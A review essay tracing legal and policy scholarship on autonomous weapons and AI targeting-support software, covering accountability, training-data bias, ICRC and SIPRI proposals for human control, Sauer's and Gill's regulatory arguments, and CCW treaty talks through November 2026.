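Hin-Yan Liu, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, thought existing legal categories did not fit these machines. Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, argued that an armed drone is not quite a weapon, because it is a platform that carries weapons and may influence when they are fired. He argued that it is not a combatant either, because the law gives combatants protections that make sense only for human beings. He illustrated the problem with surrender, which in law takes place between opposing combatants. When Iraqi soldiers surrendered to an American drone in the 1991 Gulf War, a person was watching through its camera. It is less clear to whom soldiers would be surrendering if no one were watching.

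Liu wanted states to carry out a new Article 36 review of the whole system, even if its parts had already passed. American military lawyers had approved the Predator drone for surveillance and the Hellfire missile as a weapon. According to Sharkey, whom Liu quoted, they then decided that the combination needed no review. Liu conceded in a footnote that this might be acceptable for the Predator, which a person controls, but he did not think it would be acceptable for a system that could choose when to fire.

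Backstrom and Henderson thought that a decision-support system also needs a legal review, even if it carries no weapon. They relied on Justin McClelland, who had written in the Review in 2003 that a system which analyses target data and supplies a target solution is part of the "means and methods of warfare" that Article 36 covers. The same issue has come up over Gospel, software the Israeli military uses to propose targets. According to AFCEA, an American defence-technology association, the legal scholar Tal Mimran wrote in an article that Gospel is both a decision-support tool, which commanders may disregard, and a means of warfare. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it as treaty law. But if Mimran is right, states that have joined must review software of this kind before they use it, even if a person makes the final decision.

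Liu's main worry was impunity. He divided responsibility into the duties someone has before acting and the account they must give afterwards. Engineers can program a machine to follow the law, perhaps more strictly than soldiers do, but it cannot be held accountable for a breach. Punishing the person closest to the machine may make them a scapegoat, because the machine's own decision may have broken the causal link between what they did and the harm. Where many machines act together as a swarm, there may be no single decision to trace. If a machine is hacked, its official controller may not have been in control of it.

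Backstrom and Henderson disagreed. Like Spoerri, whom they cited, they held the people who authorise an autonomous weapon responsible, but they added that a commander is not automatically guilty when something goes wrong. Their view is the better starting point, because a commander who releases a weapon knowing that he cannot predict what it will hit has made a decision for which a court can judge him. The state also remains responsible for what its armed forces do. But Liu identified a gap in criminal law, where prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. A commander who reasonably trusted a well-tested system may have committed no crime, even if it killed dozens of civilians.

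Liu suggested a new legal category covering both autonomous and remote systems. The idea has not gained wide support. The ICRC treats autonomous systems as weapons and excludes ordinary remote-controlled drones from its definition of them. Liu's concern with machines that "significantly influence the decision" to use force is more relevant today, because it applies well to decision-support software.

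### How bias gets into the data

Backstrom and Henderson's software learned from targets that people had approved, but they said little about what would happen if those people had been wrong. Nema Milaninia addressed that problem in no. 913, in *Biases in machine learning models and big data analytics* (2021), which explained how common human biases affect machine-learning models and what this means for international criminal law and IHL. A simple example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. It had learned from the CVs of past applicants, most of them men, and marked women down. The article does not represent the views of the prosecutor's office of the International Criminal Court (ICC) or of Google.

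His military example was the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. The aircrew mistook the hospital for another building, which they believed the Taliban held. When the aircraft's system later pointed to the right building, they kept the hospital as their target. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. Better use of the equipment might have prevented the attack. But if someone had recorded the hospital as a correctly identified target and trained a model on that record, the model would have learned the crew's mistake.

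Gaps in the data can be as harmful as errors. Milaninia cites a study by Nils Weidmann, which found that the media report more wartime attacks where there is mobile phone coverage. A model trained on such reports may classify an area without coverage as peaceful. Victims of sexual violence often do not report it, so a model will tend to underestimate that too. Much of what people in Afghanistan say and write is in languages that are rare on the internet, so a model has little data to learn from.

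These gaps matter in court because judges sometimes infer a plan from a pattern. The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges, for instance, upheld a finding that a pattern of forced removals in Kosovo was evidence of a common plan. If software finds the pattern, the defence will want to know whether the pattern reflects the crimes themselves or how they were reported.

Investigators still have good reason to want such software. The trial of the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić involved 377 witnesses and over 10,000 exhibits, and phones and social media have since multiplied the material. In 2017 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli that relied on videos of killings posted online. Judges can issue a warrant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Biased analysis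 is therefore more likely to go unnoticed in the early stages, when prosecutors choose which crimes and suspects to pursue.

People also tend to trust a computer's answer too much, which researchers call automation bias. Milaninia cited the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge in Wisconsin had considered a score from commercial software that predicts reoffending. The state's supreme court allowed this in 2016, provided that judges receive written warnings about the software's limits. A warning would probably do little for an officer with a few minutes to approve a target. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so an officer who knows that a model is weak in a certain language or district should look for another source.

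Later work has mostly confirmed this account and applied it more closely to targeting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) pointed to the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, traced bias through four stages of a system's life, which means that cleaning the training data would not be enough to remove it. They also noted that IHL forbids adverse distinction on grounds such as race, sex or religion. A system that is accurate on average could therefore still be unlawful if its errors fell mainly on one group. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), a post on the ICRC's blog, adds that bias goes beyond gender and race, and that it may make a system mistake civilians for threats or fail to detect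 them. Operators who review only the targets a system proposes will not notice the civilians it has missed.

Aid organisations have a similar problem. Michael Pizzi, Mila Romanoff and Tim Engelhardt, also in no. 913, drew on consultations with experts around the world about AI in humanitarian work. They wanted international human rights law to be the minimum standard for these systems, with ethics setting higher standards and filling gaps where the law had no rules. One advantage is that states have already agreed to the law, while every organisation can write its own ethical principles. *How AI learns and what it misses* (2025), another post on the ICRC's blog, argues that the danger comes less from bad intentions than from poorly matched data and the assumptions built into it. For example, an agency that estimates hunger from mobile phone records may overlook people too poor to own a phone.

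### What the ICRC meant by human-centred

The ICRC position paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict*, which appears in no. 913, first came out in June 2019. It covers three military uses: robots and weapons with growing autonomy, cyber and information warfare, and decision-making. The ICRC thought decision-making might be the most far-reaching, because militaries can use the same kinds of software to help decide whom to attack and whom to detain and for how long, and to predict what an enemy will do next.

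The ICRC used "human-centred" to mean that AI should serve the people who take decisions in war, not replace them. The law places its obligations on people, so commanders must be able to make the judgements it requires of them, using software as a tool. They need time to think at human speed, and systems whose behaviour they can predict and whose results they can understand and question. The ICRC applied this approach to every use of AI that puts people's lives, liberty or dignity at risk, in detention as well as in attacks.

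According to Wavell Room, a British military website, the ICRC accepted that software which collects and analyses information faster and more widely could help people make decisions that reduce the danger to civilians. Wavell Room recommends checking the results against several sources, which is sound advice but takes time, and armies buy the software largely to save time. Backstrom and Henderson had already written that decision-support systems were meant to remove the "severe bottlenecks" that human analysis and decision cause, but the ICRC wanted to keep some of those bottlenecks.

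### Practical limits on autonomy

For weapons that do select their own targets, the ICRC and SIPRI worked out what human control could consist of in practice. Their joint report, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, came out in June 2020, and the Review printed its executive summary under *Reports* (2021). They proposed three kinds of measures, which commanders would combine to suit the situation:

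- Limits on the weapon: what types of target it may attack, over what area and for how long, and with what force. It should also have a way to shut down if something goes wrong.
- Limits on the surroundings: using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping them out with barriers and warnings while it operates.
- Supervision: a person watches the weapon and can step in when necessary.

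Backstrom and Henderson had already suggested narrow target lists and a human overseer. The main addition since then is the emphasis on time and place. A commander who knows what is on a stretch of sea at noon can judge an attack there five minutes later, but that knowledge is of little use if the weapon is still searching the next day. *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military website Grounded Curiosity, sets out the ICRC's belief that human control is a necessary limit on autonomous weapons.

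The measures are not equally dependable. Supervision needs a working radio link and time to react. Excluding civilians is feasible at sea but rarely in a city. Human control therefore depends mostly on limits that people set before launch. These limits became central to the ICRC's treaty recommendations in 2021.

These limits on autonomous weapons largely do not cover decision-support systems, because a person formally approves each attack. An army could comply with every limit and still have its officers approve hundreds of targets a day based only on a percentage. Human control over decision-support systems depends on how much time the person approving an attack has and what information he can see.

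## The 2020 case for regulation and the treaty talks up to 2026

An army can adopt limits like these on its own, but its enemies are not obliged to follow. Since 2014 states have discussed common rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with protocols on blinding lasers, incendiary weapons and other arms. Christof Heyns had raised the subject in the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, and several delegations, including the main owners and users of armed drones, then pressed to move it to the CCW. Experts met informally until 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The group agreed that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. It drafted ten guiding principles in 2018 and an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's member states adopted them that November. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons,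 because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The principles are not legally binding, and about thirty countries were already asking for a treaty.

In no. 913, Frank Sauer called for a binding rule on human control. In another article in the issue, Amandeep Gill, an Indian ambassador who had chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, argued that diplomats put too much weight on treaties and proposed a looser arrangement.

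### Sauer on why regulation is difficult

Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belonged to ICRAC, the group that Asaro and Sharkey helped found. In 2016 he called for a ban in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, an article for the Arms Control Association. He described autonomous weapons as future machines that would operate in open surroundings for long periods and might learn, but admitted that the distinction between these and existing automatic systems was artificial. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) dropped that distinction and wrote of "regulation" instead of a ban.

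Sauer thought the CCW had wasted its first years looking for a definition. Arms control traditionally defines a type of hardware, such as a missile, and then counts or forbids it. This does not work for autonomy, because engineers can add it to almost any weapon and an inspector cannot see it from the outside. Sauer therefore defined autonomy by function, as the ICRC does, to mean that the machine selects and attacks the target by itself. By this standard, autonomous weapons had existed for decades, among them the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

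Sauer wanted states to accept a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The duty would demand more in some situations than in others. For example, a frigate on the open sea might run its defences automatically for short periods, firing only at incoming anti-ship missiles. Sauer counted this as human control, even though nobody approves each shot. But if a tank in a city uses AI to aim its gun faster, a person who understands the situation would have to trigger every shell.

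Sauer's 2020 case for regulation is closer to Asaro's 2012 call for a ban than the different terms suggest. Asaro also defined autonomy by function, and he too wanted a person meaningfully involved in each decision to use lethal force. The main difference is that Sauer's rule varies with the target and the setting, so it permits the frigate's defences from the start, whereas Asaro left borderline cases to negotiators. Sauer's rule is easier for navies to accept but also easier to evade, because a government can always argue that its circumstances call for less control.

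The second difficulty was autonomy's military value. Blinding lasers were an exotic weapon that states could give up with little military loss, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other arms. Autonomy promises advantages almost everywhere. One operator can direct dozens of machines, the enemy has no radio link to jam, and the weapon reacts without waiting for a distant human. Sauer thought speed was the main reason armies wanted autonomy. He was also writing during what he called an "arms control winter", after the United States and Russia had abandoned their treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

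### Why he thought it imperative all the same

Sauer argued that the long-term risks outweigh these gains, even for the great powers. Autonomy is mostly software, which others can steal or copy for almost nothing, so no country would keep its lead for long. Drones had already spread this way. By his count, thirty-eight countries had armed drones, as did groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis.

The software also brings new weaknesses. A strip of reflective tape can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, and an enemy would try much harder to deceive a weapon. Sauer cited an estimate that even good programmers leave 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a weapon with ten million lines of code would contain 1,000 to 5,000 errors.

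His greatest concern was that two sides' machines would react to each other before anyone could intervene. Trading algorithms have caused sudden market crashes in this way. In a war game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, players set their forces to full automatic to signal resolve. In one case the machines then used force in a situation nobody had foreseen, and the conflict escalated by accident. Sauer contrasted this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly from a gut feeling and partly because he distrusted the system. (Sauer places this during the NATO exercise Able Archer, which in fact took place some weeks later.)

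One war game and some analogies cannot show how likely such an escalation is, but they help explain why a state might want a treaty even if it also wants the weapons. Each side gains from being faster than the other, but if both hand the decision to fire to machines, both lose the chance to stop a mistake.

The other half of Sauer's case was that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, including that of combatants. To the objection that nobody can define dignity, he replied that IHL relies on the concepts of civilians and proportionality, though it defines civilians only by what they are not and puts no number on proportionality. He also cited a 2006 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would be using the passengers as mere instruments. But the court treated a plane carrying only the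 attackers differently, and enemy soldiers are more like the attackers than the passengers. The decision therefore gives little support to his claim about combatants.

### Why he thought it feasible

Sauer did not expect Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin to agree on anything soon, so he hoped for pressure from the public. In a 2018 survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of people across the countries polled opposed autonomous weapons, including 52 per cent in the United States, 59 per cent in China and 60 per cent in Russia. Meanwhile, he thought, the CCW could make progress in three steps:

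1. Agree on language that describes autonomy as a function and affirms that people must control weapons.
2. Share case studies of particular weapons and situations, to learn what control requires in each.
3. Work out a scheme with minimum standards for the design of weapons, such as the screens and controls an operator uses, and rules for supervision that depend on the target, the surroundings and the length of the mission.

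He doubted that even all three would produce more than "soft law", such as a political declaration or a list of good practices. He thought the talks might also collapse, in which case another forum would have to turn the idea of human control into law.

In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, Sauer argued that Germany should meanwhile adopt a national guideline, and that this would bring no military disadvantage. The second claim is more plausible for a rule that exempts missile defence than for one that requires a soldier to fire every tank shell.

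### Gill on what diplomats can still do

Gill (2021), in *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, began with the diplomats' working methods. Arms control forums meet rarely and briefly. The CCW's experts met for five days in 2017, because some states had not paid their dues, then for ten in 2018 and seven in 2019. The forums' agendas are fixed in advance, and governments do nearly all the talking, although private companies develop most of the technology. In his years at two UN disarmament bodies, from 2010 to 2017, Gill saw no exchange with industry.

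Diplomats were also used to objects they could count. A country that wants plutonium for a bomb has to separate it from spent fuel, and inspectors can watch for that. Digital tools have no comparable step to watch for, and police monitoring a terrorist plot can use the same malware as an attacker.

As chair, Gill kept the dispute over definitions from stopping the talks. In what he called a "LEGO exercise", delegations listed characteristics a definition might include without having to choose among them. He suspected that some remembered the failed 2011 CCW talks on cluster munitions, since a definition can quietly exempt one country's weapons. The group also divided the vague idea of human control into stages, from political direction before development, through testing and use, to an assessment afterwards. Governments could then ask who was responsible at each stage. These methods kept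 delegations in the talks, but they also allowed states to agree on principles without giving up any weapon.

For the future Gill proposed three levels of rules: standards set by industry, regulation by each state, and international norms. At the CCW the eleven principles would form the core, and states would add:

- shared understandings on how to review weapons under IHL and rule out those that cannot comply;
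- shared understandings on how people and military AI should work together, including systems that carry no weapon;
- a regular discussion of new technology, with engineers and companies taking part.

The second item would cover decision-support software, which most of the limits on autonomous weapons do not. Sauer had deliberately left out the earlier stages of targeting. But each state would carry out Gill's understandings as it saw fit, with only peer pressure from other states, which is weakest on a government at war. Gill answered that principles can lead to binding rules later.

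### The case against both

The military objection is hard for Sauer to answer because he accepted so much of it. If speed wins battles, a state that keeps a person in control has to trust that its enemy does too. Sauer wrote that nobody can see from the outside how far a weapon depends on people, and his three steps include no way to check. Gill suggested that states or companies could audit designs, training data and test results. Audits would help investigators after an attack but would not reassure an opponent beforehand. Much of IHL has the same weakness, because nobody can inspect a commander's judgement of proportionality in advance either.

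Some governments also think the existing law is enough. Russia argued in a 2019 paper that states could address the concerns through "faithful implementation" of existing norms. This is a serious position, since the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. But states disagree about how much a person must know or decide before a machine attacks, which those rules do not specify.

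Russia prefers existing law for autonomous weapons, but not for new technology in general. Gill quotes its comments on a 2020 UN report about cyber security, where Russia called for a specialised legal instrument while the United States wanted to work with existing law. Russia's position on autonomous weapons therefore seems to have more to do with the weapons than with legal principle.

The last obstacle is that the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Gill valued the CCW because the states that matter most for military AI all belong to it, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Their membership also lets each of them block a treaty there.

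### From the ICRC's recommendations to a draft text

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states adopt new binding rules. The rules would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to target people, including soldiers. They would restrict other autonomous weapons, with limits like those the ICRC had worked out with SIPRI. This combines a partial ban with the kind of regulation Sauer described. The frigate in his example could keep its missile defences.

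In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW moved more slowly. Its members asked the expert group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, as chair, developed a draft known as the rolling text. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries agreed.

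The UN and the ICRC appealed to states again in August 2026, and the ICRC restated its case for binding rules in a working paper that month. In September the experts agreed on a set of elements, which was roughly Sauer's first step. But Magnus Løvold, who writes a disarmament newsletter and favours a treaty, thought the United States and Russia had heavily diluted the text.

Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold also reported, in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028. Either plan would have given diplomats more time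 than the five to ten days a year that Gill had complained of. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) summarises the Guardian's reporting on governments' positions before the conference. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding treaty, and the United Kingdom did not join the fifty. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with IHL, which resembles the national level of Gill's scheme with little above it.

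### The mandate of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Two days later the ICRC, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots gave its midweek count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count may include some states that were only open to negotiating, but a clear majority of the 128 parties backed Schialer's proposal.

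The majority then gave way step by step. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded how the wording changed between Friday afternoon and early Saturday:

1. Negotiate a "framework protocol", later simply a "protocol".
2. Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol".
3. Drop the presumption, leaving "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
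4. At about 2 a.m.: "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3.30 a.m.: "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Russia reportedly objected to both the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

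*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, calling the result a significant step forward. There was some progress, since the 2023 mandate let the experts formulate only elements of an instrument, and now they may draft the instrument itself. But it is still as unclear as it was in 2023 whether the instrument will bind anyone, and Russia or the United States can still block both the text and its adoption as a protocol. Løvold concluded that states wanting a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. Other states did this for landmines in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

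Sauer's forecast has held up well. The CCW has produced no binding rule, and the three presidents he named are in power in 2026. His hope for public pressure has fared worse. In the survey he cited, majorities opposed autonomous weapons even in the two countries whose governments most resisted regulation. Gill expected that principles could lead to binding rules, but this has not happened in the seven years since states adopted the eleven guiding principles.

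Gill became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022. Cordula Droege, who had written on cyber warfare in no. 886, later became the ICRC's chief legal officer. In October 2026 she published an ICRC article on limits for military AI. The Review also issued a call for papers on the human cost of weapons in 2026.
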